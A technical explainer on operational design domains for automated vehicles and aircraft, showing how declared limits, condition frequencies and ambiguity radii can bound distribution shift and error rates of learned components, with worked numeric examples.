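# Operational design domains as a basis for bounding distribution shift

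## What are an operational design domain and an ambiguity radius?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions in which an automated system may operate. The term comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer might limit a car's self-driving mode to motorways, dry roads and daylight. Aviation has since adopted it, and other fields are following. Developers test a system on one body of data, but the system meets somewhat different data after release. The ambiguity radius, a term from statistics, is a number that caps how much the two may differ if a guarantee derived from the test data is still to hold. Unlike an ODD, which is written in words and ranges, the radius enters a theorem as a single number that someone must justify.

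### What a declaration contains

In J3016, its document on the levels of driving automation, the engineering society SAE International defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which designers specifically intended a driving automation system to function. These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) reports that the European aviation regulator EASA uses a similar definition and extends it to any AI-based system.

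Taxonomies standardize how to write down the conditions, which the definition leaves open. An early one, PAS 1883, was the British Standards Institution (BSI)'s *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), which gave the minimum hierarchy of attributes that a declaration should use. It contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying that standard. ISO 34503 sorts attributes into scenery (zones, lanes, junctions), environmental conditions (rain, wind, fog, light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). ISO (2023) intends it mainly for level 3 and level 4 systems, which drive themselves only within stated limits. A level 5 system has an unlimited ODD.

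A short declaration for an imaginary shuttle bus could read:

> The shuttle may operate in Sweden, in traffic lanes with clear markings, at up to 30 km/h, by day or under working street lights, in rain of up to 5 mm/h, and never in snow or fog.

Real declarations are much longer, and software can check them. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO taxonomy into code. Its sample ODD specifies Sweden as the region, traffic on the right and a speed limit of 15. A shared template caps the speed limit at 30, so entering 31 produces an error. The sample ODD is restrictive, meaning it permits only what it lists, whereas a permissive ODD permits everything except what it excludes. If trams aren't mentioned, they are outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one.

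An ODD includes relations among attributes as well as the attributes' ranges. Christensen and colleagues call the attributes and their ranges the taxonomy, and the relations the ontology. A car's speed and an aircraft's altitude are attributes. Relations include how a car's smallest possible turning circle depends on its speed, and how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. In their mathematical version, the ODD is the set of points in attribute space that satisfy every relation. If two attributes each run from 0 to 2 and a relation caps their sum at 2, the ranges describe a square and the ODD is half of it. For the shuttle, a rule that halves the top speed in rain would be a relation. Christensen and colleagues consider many relations almost impossible to write down in advance, for instance where they depend on the weather.

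### The place where the system is used

An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for. The conditions where an operator deploys it are its target operational domain (TOD). ISO 34503 defines the TOD as the conditions in which the system is expected to operate, and FAME's glossary entry *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024) repeats this wording. BSI (2023) describes it as the real-world conditions that the system may experience once deployed. Both add that a TOD can include conditions outside the ODD. For example, it will snow some winters in the shuttle's town, even if the shuttle's ODD excludes snow.

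Neither definition includes how often each condition occurs, which is a serious omission for an argument about error rates. Two towns can have the same list of conditions, but one has rain for 10% of operating hours and the other for 30%. Comparing a deployment with a test set requires those frequencies, so from here on the TOD includes them. The condition mix of a deployment or dataset is its probability distribution over conditions.

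### Two ways for the data to shift

The frequencies matter most for learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists examples from object detection and trajectory prediction to motion planning and low-level control. Nobody wrote the rule by which such a component maps inputs to outputs, so much of the evidence about it comes from running it on samples. An error rate measured this way describes how the component performs on the distribution the samples came from. That distribution, usually the one the test data came from, is the reference distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between it and the distribution the system meets in operation.

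Write c for a condition, meaning one setting of the ODD's attributes, and x for what the sensors deliver. The distribution of inputs is then

P(x) = Σ p(c) · P(x | c),

with the sum running over conditions. Shift can enter through either factor.

Suppose the shuttle's pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 6% in rain. On test data with 10% rain, it misses 1.5% overall. In a town with 30% rain, it misses 2.5%. The overall miss rate rises because the condition mix p(c) changes, while the detector and its miss rate in each condition stay the same.

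The other possibility is a residual shift, which is a change in P(x | c), the distribution of inputs under one declared condition. For example, the rain still falls at 5 mm/h and at the same hour, but a film of grease has built up on the camera housing and raises the miss rate in rain from 6% to 9%. If the ODD has no attribute for grease, the declared condition is the same before and after. With both shifts at once, the shuttle's overall miss rate is 3.4%.

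### Three distances and the set they define

Capping a shift requires measuring it. In the shuttle example, it rains in 10% of the test data and 30% of the deployment. If rain always falls at 5 mm/h, there are only two outcomes, dry and wet, and the standard distances between distributions give quite different numbers for the same change.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each outcome. For the distributions (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9), it is ½(|0.3 − 0.1| + |0.7 − 0.9|) = 0.2. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event.

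*Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio of deployment to test probabilities, weighted by the deployment probabilities. Here it is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154. Swapping test and deployment gives 0.116, so the order matters. If the test data contained no rain, the divergence would be infinite, whereas total variation would be 0.3.

Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence are both f-divergences. For a reference distribution P and an operating distribution Q, an f-divergence is Σ p · f(q/p), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation, and f(z) = z ln z gives Kullback–Leibler. These distances depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on how much the outcomes differ from each other, so replacing the 5 mm/h rain with a cloudburst at the same frequencies changes neither value.

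*Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance you must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Here you must move a probability of 0.2 from 0 to 5 mm/h, so the distance is 0.2 × 5 = 1 mm/h. With cloudbursts of 50 mm/h, it would be 10 mm/h.

Given one of these distances and a number ε, the ambiguity set is every operating distribution whose distance from the reference distribution is at most ε, and ε is the ambiguity radius. The worst-case risk is the component's highest error rate under any distribution in the set. A guarantee that holds for the worst case also holds for the actual deployment if the deployment's distribution is in the set.

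The worst-case risk over an ambiguity set can be much higher than the risk in the conditions the set was meant to include. Suppose the set has a total variation radius of 0.2 around the shuttle's test data, just large enough to include the rainier town. The detector's miss rate in that town was 2.5%, but its worst-case risk over the whole set is 21.5%, which is the measured 1.5% plus the radius. This is because the set contains every distribution of images within 0.2, including one that replaces a fifth of the images, all of them ones the detector handles, with images on which it fails. A very large radius therefore makes the bound too loose to be useful, and a small radius needs to be justified.

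### Robust conformal prediction for runtime verification

Two published guarantees show what the radius does. Both build on conformal prediction, which uses a record of past errors to bound the next one. Lindemann and colleagues explain that one collects K errors from a calibration set, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The next error is at most that value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2,000 errors and δ = 0.2, the bound is the 1,601st smallest error. The method needs no model of the component, but it requires the new error to come from the same distribution as the old ones (strictly, the errors must be exchangeable), and a deployment can easily violate this condition.

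*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) relaxes that requirement. In runtime verification, part of a system's trajectory has already happened, and the task is to bound the probability that the whole trajectory will satisfy a specification, such as an aircraft staying above a given height. A neural network predicts the rest of the trajectory, and the error is how far the predicted safety margin exceeds the actual one. The paper assumes that the f-divergence between the deployment and calibration distributions is at most ε, and uses a higher quantile of the calibration errors to account for the shift. For total variation, the quantile level rises from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + ε, with a small correction for sample size.

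In their running example they took one simulated F-16 flight, added random noise to its height, and required the aircraft to stay at or above 60 feet. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 in deployment. With a radius of 0.142, the bound moves from the 1,601st smallest error to about the 1,885th. They repeated the experiment 50 times, aiming for 80% coverage, and for their most direct algorithm only the version with the radius reached it. (Two more interpretable variants reached 80% even without the radius, because they were already conservative.)

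Under total variation, the bound becomes infinite, and so useless, once the radius ε is as large as the allowed failure probability δ. A component that may fail once in 1,000 times therefore needs a radius below 0.001. The amount of calibration data needed also grows as ε approaches δ. For this component, the condition that Zhao and colleagues derive requires 999 trajectories with no shift and 9,999 with a radius of 0.0009. The shuttle's change in rainfall alone had a total variation of 0.2, which is 200 times the 0.001 limit.

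There is some relief in the fact that the theorem needs a bound only on the shift in prediction errors. Computing errors from trajectories can shrink an f-divergence but never enlarge it. Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box, is a case in point. In calibration the box starts anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60 on each of two axes; in deployment the range is 0.41 to 0.61. The two distributions of start positions differ by almost 0.1 in total variation, yet the estimated shift in errors for the direct algorithm was 0.051. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the start positions would be infinite, since the box never starts beyond 0.60 in calibration.)

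Zhao and colleagues got the value 0.051 by comparing samples from both distributions, including the shifted one. They did this to validate their algorithms, and suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice. An engineer who has no deployment data yet has no sample from the shifted distribution and would have to get ε some other way.

### Statistical reachability under shift

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, ask which states a system can reach within a fixed time when they have a simulator but no equations for it. They train a neural network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state, compute the region that the network's predictions can occupy, and widen that region by a bound on the network's error. They get this bound from the same robust form of conformal prediction.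 The widened region is a tube through time that contains the real trajectory with a stated probability, for every real system within the ambiguity radius of the simulator.

A tube that holds with 95% confidence in the simulator holds with confidence of at least 0.95 − τ in deployment, where τ is the radius in total variation. They call τ a user-specified parameter and acknowledge that its true value is usually unknown beforehand. For their tests, they fixed τ first, then raised the noise in the simulated system until the estimated shift came close to τ without exceeding it. The table gives the share of trajectories whose error stayed within the bound.

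| System and change in noise variance | Radius supplied | Estimated shift | Coverage required | Coverage with the radius | Coverage if the shift is ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadcopter, × 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 88.58% | 70.86% |
| Quadcopter, × 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 80.50% | 49.64% |
| Unstable oscillator, × 1.9 | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 95.87% | 55.73% |

The error bound failed every time the shift was ignored. The quadcopter's final tube still contained all 10,000 test trajectories without the radius, presumably because the other approximations had already widened it. But for the oscillator, the tube's coverage dropped to 56.52%.

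These experiments worked because Hashemi and colleagues controlled the shift. In a real deployment, the engineer doesn't control the shift and must choose a large enough radius beforehand. The kind of shift also matters. Zhao and colleagues moved the box, and a declaration could list the box's permitted positions. Hashemi and colleagues left the starting states unchanged and made the system noisier, so a list of permitted starting states would not reflect the shift.

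### If the true shift is larger than the radius

Both theorems cover only distributions inside the ambiguity set, so the stated probability isn't guaranteed outside it. Under total variation, a weaker guarantee still holds, because coverage can fall by no more than the amount by which the shift exceeds the radius. If someone supplied a radius of 0.15 and claimed 80% coverage, and the true shift was 0.35, coverage would still be at least 60%. But calculating that 60% requires knowing the true shift, which was unknown. The original calculation also wouldn't show that the shift had exceeded the radius, because the bound depends on the calibration data and the supplied radius, neither of which changes when the deployment does.

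So the radius has to come from outside the theorem. An ODD does not supply one by itself, though it looks like a natural source because it already limits where the system will run. It is a set of conditions, with no frequencies attached and no test data from which to measure a distance. Even Christensen and colleagues, who construct an ODD from recorded operating data, keep the count of how often each condition occurred only as supporting evidence, with no effect on the shape of the domain. The format of Skoglund and colleagues allows probabilities, but their sample ODD uses none.

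An ambiguity radius is a distance between two distributions of a particular component's inputs or errors. Deriving it from an operational design domain's list of permitted conditions seems to require knowing how often each condition occurs and how it affects the sensor data, plus some reason to believe that the list omits nothing that matters much. This would be unnecessary if the declared limits alone kept the distance small.

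## Do declared limits by themselves bound the shift?

Declared limits bound the shift only loosely. They restrict which conditions can occur but not how often, so a deployment can respect every limit and still have a very different mix of conditions from the test data. Depending on the distance used to measure the shift, the limits give either no finite bound or one so large that a guarantee built on it is almost useless. Limits are more useful for bounding the error rate directly, though this requires test results for every permitted condition.

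### The same limits allow very different mixes

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD by its parameters, their admissible ranges and, "when relevant", how often values occur. Its example includes a learned component for take-off, with airspeed between Mach 0 and Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitude between −1,300 and 15,000 feet. An airline that flies only from coastal airports and one based at 13,000 feet in the Andes would both stay within these limits, but the component would receive quite different inputs in the two cases.

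To see what this does to an error rate, take a pedestrian detector whose ODD permits just four conditions:

| Condition | Share of test data | Share in winter | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry day | 70% | 35% | 0.5% |
| Rainy day | 15% | 25% | 1% |
| Dry night | 12% | 25% | 2% |
| Rainy night | 3% | 15% | 6% |

On the test data the detector misses 0.92% of pedestrians on average. In winter it misses 1.83%, about twice as many, while still operating within its ODD. The total variation between the two mixes is ½(0.35 + 0.10 + 0.13 + 0.12) = 0.35. The limits would also allow a much larger change. For instance, an operator could use the vehicle only on rainy nights, when the detector misses 6% of pedestrians.

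*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines the failure probability of a learned model as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. That probability depends on how often each input occurs, and Pai considers a careful description of these frequencies a key requirement when defining an ODD.

Pai's paper uses the example of a neural network that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. A sign counts as detected if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. To meet the safety target, the network can miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% on test data, which leaves a margin of 2.4 percentage points. An engineer who doesn't know which images the network misses can rely on that margin only if the total variation between the test and operating distributions is at most 0.024. For the four-condition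 detector, the total variation between the test mix and the winter mix was nearly fifteen times that limit.

### Conditions missing from the test data

An f-divergence depends on the ratio q(c)/p(c), where q(c) is a condition's share in operation and p(c) its share in the test data. If a permitted condition occurs in operation but not in the tests, the denominator is zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that prepare for a worst-case distribution, shows that whether the divergence is then finite depends on how fast the function f grows. For Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for the χ² divergence with f(z) = (z − 1)², f grows faster than linearly, so the divergence is infinite however rare the condition is. For example, if an ODD permits fog and the test data have none, one foggy morning a year in operation makes the divergence infinite.

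Total variation is an exception, because its f grows only linearly. According to an earlier survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019), the worst-case distribution under Kullback–Leibler divergence can drop scenarios that the reference distribution contains but can't add any, while under total variation it can also add new ones.

In some of this literature, the restriction applies whichever divergence is used. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take the worst case only over distributions that give zero probability to any event that has zero probability under the reference distribution, so a larger radius wouldn't bring the foggy morning into the set.

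If every permitted condition does appear in the test data, there is a finite bound. Let p_min be the share of the rarest condition. Since no q(c) exceeds 1,

Σ q(c) ln(q(c)/p(c)) ≤ Σ q(c) ln(1/p(c)) ≤ ln(1/p_min).

For the four-condition detector, this bound is ln(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats (the unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence with natural logarithms). The divergence reaches the bound if the detector operates only on rainy nights. The winter mix has a divergence of 0.31 nats. The largest possible total variation is 1 − p_min, which is 0.97 here.

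These bounds get weaker as the declaration gets more detailed. Among k conditions, the rarest makes up at most 1/k of the test data, so the Kullback–Leibler bound is at least ln k. Ten attributes with five settings each give about 9.8 million conditions, so the bound is at least 16 nats even if the test data cover all of them equally.

All this concerns condition mixes, whereas a guarantee needs a bound on the distribution of inputs or errors. Write K(x|c) for the distribution of sensor inputs x under condition c, and suppose for now that it's the same in testing and operation, so the residual shift is zero. Then an f-divergence between the inputs is no larger than the one between the mixes. The proof takes two steps. For any input x, the ratio of its probability in operation to its probability in testing is

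q(x)/p(x) = Σ p(c|x) · q(c)/p(c),

which is an average of the conditions' ratios, weighted by how likely each condition is given x in the test data. Because f is convex, f of an average is at most the average of f. Averaging over all test inputs then gives

Σ p(x) f(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ p(c) f(q(c)/p(c)).

The two sides are equal if each input could have come from only one condition. If a camera can't distinguish drizzle from dry weather, a change in how often it drizzles shifts the inputs by less than it shifts the mix. So the winter mix shifts the detector's inputs by at most 0.35 in total variation and 0.31 nats. The result doesn't hold if the residual shift isn't zero, as with the shuttle's greasy camera.

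A radius of 3.5 nats is finite but hard to use. Suppose the aim is 80% coverage, as in Zhao and colleagues' F-16 example, but with the radius measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of total variation. Some distributions within 3.5 nats of the reference raise a failure probability of two in a billion to 20%. The calibration data would therefore have to support a bound that fails only about twice in a billion cases, which takes around 500 million recorded errors.

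Most of that requirement comes from converting the limits into a divergence. No mix of the four conditions can make any event more than 1/0.03, or about 33, times as likely as in the test data. An error bound that fails with probability 0.6% on the test distribution therefore fails with probability at most 20% under every permitted mix, and 166 recorded errors are enough to set such a bound. The Kullback–Leibler ball requires many more because it includes distributions that no mix of the four conditions could produce.

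### Distances in mm/h, lux and km/h

A Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move, so it stays finite even for conditions that the tests left out, provided the permitted ranges are finite. It can't exceed the diameter of the permitted range, which is the largest distance between any two permitted conditions. If the test mix is known, a slightly tighter bound is the average distance from the test conditions to the permitted condition farthest from them on average. In the four-condition example, if a change between dry and rain counts as 1 and a change between day and night counts as 1, the diameter is 2. The tighter bound is 0.70 × 2 + 0.15 + 0.12 = 1.67, which is the distance from the test mix to operating only on rainy nights. The winter mix is at a distance of 0.47.

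Counting each change as 1 was arbitrary, and real attributes have units. In Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, altitude spans 16,300 feet and airspeed spans Mach 0.4, so the diameter is almost exactly 16,300 and airspeed has almost no effect on it. A road vehicle might have limits of 5 mm/h for rain, 30 km/h for speed, and 10 lux (street lamps) to 100,000 lux (sunshine) for light. A change of 1,000 lux at midday, which a camera would hardly register, then counts 200 times as much as a change from no rain to the heaviest allowed. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, light would span only 4 units.

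The mathematics doesn't determine which scale to use. The 2024 *Distributionally Robust Optimization* allows almost any non-negative cost function for moving probability from one point to another, provided the cost is zero when the two points are the same. A sensible choice would give equal distances to changes that affect the component equally, but ranges alone don't contain that information.

Changing the scale also changes the guarantee. If a change in rain and a change in light each count as 1, the detector's miss rate varies by at most 5 percentage points per unit of distance, a maximum reached when a rainy day becomes a rainy night. The bound for the winter mix is then 0.92 + 5 × 0.47 = 3.27%. If a change in rain counts as 4 and a change in light as 5, the miss rate varies by at most 1 point per unit, the winter mix is at a distance of 2.13, and the bound falls to 0.92 + 1 × 2.13 =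 3.05%.

The distance between mixes also has to become a distance between inputs, this time without assuming that the residual shift is zero. Let P_C and Q_C be the condition mixes in testing and operation, K_P(x|c) and K_Q(x|c) the corresponding distributions of inputs under each condition, and P and Q the resulting distributions of all inputs. Let L be the sensitivity of K_P to the condition, meaning the smallest number for which

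W₁(K_P(·|c), K_P(·|c′)) ≤ L · d(c, c′)

for all permitted conditions c and c′, where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance and d the distance between conditions.

Let H be a third distribution with the operating mix but the test-time sensor behaviour, so that c is drawn from Q_C and then x from K_P(x|c). By the triangle inequality, W₁(Q, P) ≤ W₁(Q, H) + W₁(H, P), and each term on the right has a simple bound.

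- Q and H have the same mix. One way to turn H into Q is to move probability only within each condition, which costs the average over Q_C of W₁(K_Q(·|c), K_P(·|c)). The cheapest way can't cost more.
- H and P have the same sensor behaviour. Pair conditions from Q_C and P_C in the cheapest way, and for each pair turn one condition's inputs into the other's. This costs at most L · d(c, c′) per pair, so at most L · W₁(Q_C, P_C) on average.

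Together these give

W₁(Q, P) ≤ L · W₁(Q_C, P_C) + E_{c∼Q_C}[W₁(K_Q(·|c), K_P(·|c))].

These are the mix term and the residual term. For example, a sensor's reported visible range might be 60 metres in dry weather and fall by 2 metres for each mm/h of rain, so L is 2 metres per mm/h. The shuttle's two mixes, with 10% and 30% rain, are 1 mm/h apart, so the mix term is 2 metres. If grease reduces the range by another 3 metres whenever it rains, the residual term is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 metres. The bound of 2.9 metres is exact in this case, because the average visible range drops from 59 to 56.1 metres.

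An engineer who knew only the 5 mm/h limit could conclude that the distance between the mixes is at most 5 mm/h and the mix term at most 10 metres. The 10-metre bound also requires L, which comes from evidence on how weather and light affect the sensor, including in permitted conditions that the tests never covered. The limit does not help bound the residual term. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD but would have fallen outside it if its description had included a missing parameter. The images from the shuttle's greasy camera could be an example.

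Total variation obeys a similar inequality without L. The distance between inputs is at most the distance between mixes plus the average distance between inputs under the same condition. But total variation can greatly overstate a small residual shift. If the grease leaves a visible smear on every rainy image, no greasy image matches a clean one, so the total variation between greasy and clean rainy images is 1. This raises the bound on the shuttle's shift from 0.2 to 0.5, although the grease raised the shuttle's miss rate by only 0.9 points.

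The Wasserstein version has its own difficulty in the last step, which turns a bound on the shift in inputs into a bound on errors. If moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most M, the expected loss rises by at most M times the Wasserstein distance. M may be moderate when the loss is the error in an estimated position, but there may be no useful M for a detector that either finds a pedestrian or doesn't, because a tiny change in the image can flip its answer.

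Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study a smooth loss of this kind. They bound an ordinarily trained model's excess loss after a shift by a constant times the Wasserstein distance, plus a remainder. They also show by example that the linear dependence on distance can't be improved. Training a model to do well on every distribution within a radius r reduces the part due to the shift, but adds a penalty that grows with r. Setting r to the diameter of the ODD would ensure that the deployment is covered, but would add the largest penalty that the declaration could justify.

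Li and colleagues also compare this approach with robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable baseline loss instead of a radius and limits how fast the loss can grow with distance. They find that a radius works better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, and that satisficing can work better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. An operator who expects a dark, wet winter knows the direction of the shift from their own forecast, not from the ODD.

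### The worst permitted condition

It's possible to skip the distance altogether. Let r(c) be the component's error rate under condition c, and r_max the highest error rate under any permitted condition, which is the worst-condition risk. Under an operating mix q, the overall error rate is

Σ q(c) r(c) ≤ r_max · Σ q(c) = r_max.

A deployment that operates only in the worst condition has an error rate of r_max, so the worst case over all condition mixes on an ODD equals the worst-condition risk. (If there are infinitely many conditions and no single worst one, some mixes still have error rates arbitrarily close to the upper limit.) The 2024 *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows more generally that the worst expected loss over all distributions on a set is the loss at the worst point of the set.

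The four-condition detector has a worst-condition risk of 6%. This bounds its risk under the winter mix and every other mix that the ODD permits, and it requires neither an ambiguity radius nor condition frequencies. Tightening the ODD's limits to exclude a bad condition lowers the bound. Without rainy nights, it would be 2%.

The table compares this bound with the others for the same detector, assuming zero residual shift and ignoring sampling error in the miss rates.

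| Information used | Bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| Average miss rate, and the largest total variation the limits allow (0.97) | 97.9% |
| Average miss rate, and the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence they allow (3.5 nats) | 84.1% |
| Miss rate in each permitted condition | 6% |
| Average miss rate, and a total variation radius of 0.35 | 35.9% |
| The same, knowing that miss rates run from 0.5% to 6% across conditions | 2.85% |
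| Miss rate in each condition, and the winter mix itself | 1.83% |

The bound of 35.9% is the average plus the radius, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1. Knowing that every condition's miss rate lies between 0.5% and 6% reduces it to 0.92 + 0.35 × (6 − 0.5) = 2.85%. The miss rate reaches this level if 35 percentage points of operation move from dry days to rainy nights. A radius of 0.35 is therefore useful, but the bounds that use only the average miss rate and the limits are far worse than the 6% that per-condition testing already gives. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022) warns in general terms that an extremely large ambiguity set gives a bound far above the true cost. A radius derived from limits alone seems to be a clear case.

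The 6% isn't really free, of course, since someone has to measure it. Only 3% of the test data come from rainy nights. In a test set of 10,000 pedestrians that's 300, of whom the detector misses 18, and a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 4% to 9%. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples would be enough to put a measured miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one with 99.9% confidence. To get that many rainy-night samples from data with the test mix would take about 880,000 in total. (Pai acknowledges that the formula is pessimistic, and a developer could also go out and collect rainy nights on purpose.)

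Nobody can test each of millions of permitted conditions, so the argument needs some assurance that the error rate doesn't jump between the tested ones. A permissive ODD makes this harder because it permits every condition that nobody thought to exclude. The bound covers only operation inside the ODD. If the vehicle spends 1% of its time outside, where it might miss everyone, the bound rises from 6% to 6.94%.

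For many components, the worst-condition risk will also be too high to accept. Few operators run a vehicle only on rainy nights, and a detector that easily meets a safety target on a realistic mix of conditions could fail it if judged by the worst-condition risk of 6%. Proving a lower bound requires some information about how often each condition occurs, though not necessarily a divergence or the complete mix. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of divergence and radius an important open question. They suggest splitting the available data into dissimilar groups and using the differences among them as a guide.

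Knowing even some of the frequencies can help a lot. Suppose the operator of the four-condition detector knows that it will rain for 40% of winter operation and be dark for 40%, but not how often the two coincide. In the worst case, rain and darkness always coincide, and the miss rate is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 2.7%, less than half the worst-condition risk. The declared limits don't include the frequency of either rain or darkness.

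## How can the frequency of permitted conditions be bounded?

Weather records, route data and fleet logs show how often conditions occurred in the past, and statistical methods give a margin of error for the estimated mix of conditions. That margin can serve as an ambiguity radius if the deployment resembles the times and places in the records. If it might not, the radius also needs an allowance for change. There are several ways to choose the allowance, but each depends on a judgment that can't be made from the records alone.

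### From records to a condition mix

Rain and darkness would each occur during 40% of winter operation, but the operator of the four-condition detector didn't know how often they would coincide, so the miss rate could be anything from 1.3% to 2.7%. An hourly weather archive narrows this range, because the date and time of each reading show whether it was dark.

Multiplying the two frequencies isn't a safe substitute, because operating conditions are rarely independent, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. Traffic is usually lighter at night, for instance, and fog may occur only in certain regions or seasons. Multiplication happens to come close here, giving 16% for rainy nights (40% × 40%) when the true share is 15%. The researchers suggest weather archives and national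 traffic surveys as sources of frequency data, and cite earlier work that also used traffic counters, accident databases and the public map OpenStreetMap.

An archive records conditions by the hour, but the detector's miss rate is per pedestrian. Suppose the winter shares of 35%, 25%, 25% and 15% were shares of hours, and the vehicle met half as many pedestrians per hour in rain as in dry weather. The shares of pedestrians would then be about 44%, 16%, 31% and 9%, and the miss rate would be 1.56% instead of 1.83%. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.15, so using shares of hours in place of shares of pedestrians can cause a larger error than a fairly generous radius would cover.

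Fleet logs avoid this conversion because they record the conditions the vehicles encountered. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe such a log for a safety monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned movement. They count each decision once, however many camera frames went into it, and tag it with its part of the ODD, such as city streets by day in dry weather at 10 to 15 m/s. They cite as a precedent a US field trial that recorded video along with vehicle data ten times a second. Analysts later noted the lighting and weather from the video.

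Logs have gaps. If a fleet stays in the depot during heavy rain, its log will contain little heavy rain, and there is no log for a town where the fleet has never operated. Logs can also lack detail about failures, and Salako and Muhammad show that a log that doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards may lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

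### From a mix to a radius

Suppose the records contain n independent observations. The total variation between the estimated mix and the true one is the largest error in the estimated probability of any group of conditions. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean) says that the estimate is too high by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Four conditions form 14 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all four. Adding up the 14 probabilities gives

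P(total variation ≥ t) ≤ 14 · e^(−2nt²),

and with k conditions the 14 becomes 2^k − 2.

Estimating the mix of conditions to within a radius of 0.10 with 95% confidence requires 282 independent observations. The worst mix within that radius of the winter estimate moves a tenth of operation from dry days, the best condition, to rainy nights, the worst. This raises the bound on the miss rate from 1.83% to 2.38%, still far below the 6% risk on rainy nights.

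It's better to centre the set on the winter estimate than on the test mix. The test mix is 0.35 from the estimate, so a set centred there would need a radius of 0.45 to cover the same distributions, and the bound would be 3.4%. Centring on the winter estimate requires a separate miss rate for each condition, which the operator of this detector has.

More conditions require more data. The same formula gives 1,259 observations for 32 conditions and about 340 million for the 9.8 million conditions of an ODD with ten five-valued attributes. An analyst would have to merge conditions or assume that most attributes don't affect each other.

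The observations also have to be independent, and hourly weather readings are not. A winter of 150 days has 3,600 hourly readings, which would give a radius of 0.028 if they were all independent. If rain comes in spells, so that three days of readings are equivalent to only one independent observation, the radius is 0.24 and the bound on the miss rate is 3.1%. Fleet logs have the same problem. Salako and Muhammad call independence between successive decisions "only approximate, at best".

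Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues use Bayesian estimation when data are scarce. The analyst starts with a prior belief about the mix of conditions and weights it as if it came from a certain number of observations, called the prior strength. Someone who expects rain 30% of the time and then sees it in 40 of 100 hours would estimate 39.5% with a prior strength of 5 and 38.3% with a prior strength of 20. Since the right strength is debatable, they try a range of values and report an interval for the distance between the test scenarios and the deployment.

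Their example has five two-valued factors, giving 32 categories, and a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately oversamples bad weather, city streets, darkness, heavy traffic and low speeds. The reported total variation between suite and deployment is only 0.0011 to 0.0045, which they interpret to mean that the suite is highly representative. This is surprisingly small for a suite designed to differ from the deployment. Apparently, the example uses the suite's own 1,600 counts as the observations of the deployment, so the two distributions differ only through a prior worth at most 20 observations. If the oversampling factors are applied to the paper's probability tables instead, the total variation between the suite and the prior belief is about 0.11.

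The interval also leaves out sampling error, because it compares the suite only with the average estimate for each prior strength. With 1,600 independent observations in 32 categories, the Hoeffding formula gives a radius of 0.089 for sampling error alone. These limitations are not flaws in the basic method, which would give more informative results with counts from real operation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that test scenarios and deployment estimates often come from the same limited dataset, and that treating them as independent can hide shared biases.

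### Sampling error and real change

The radius from the Hoeffding formula shrinks towards zero as n grows, as do most radii in the theory of robust learning. Li and colleagues review guarantees based on Wasserstein distance, in which the radius is proportional to n^(−1/d) for data with d > 2 dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. Later work found faster rates for some models, but the radius still shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues conclude that these guarantees protect against overfitting to a finite sample, not against a substantial shift.

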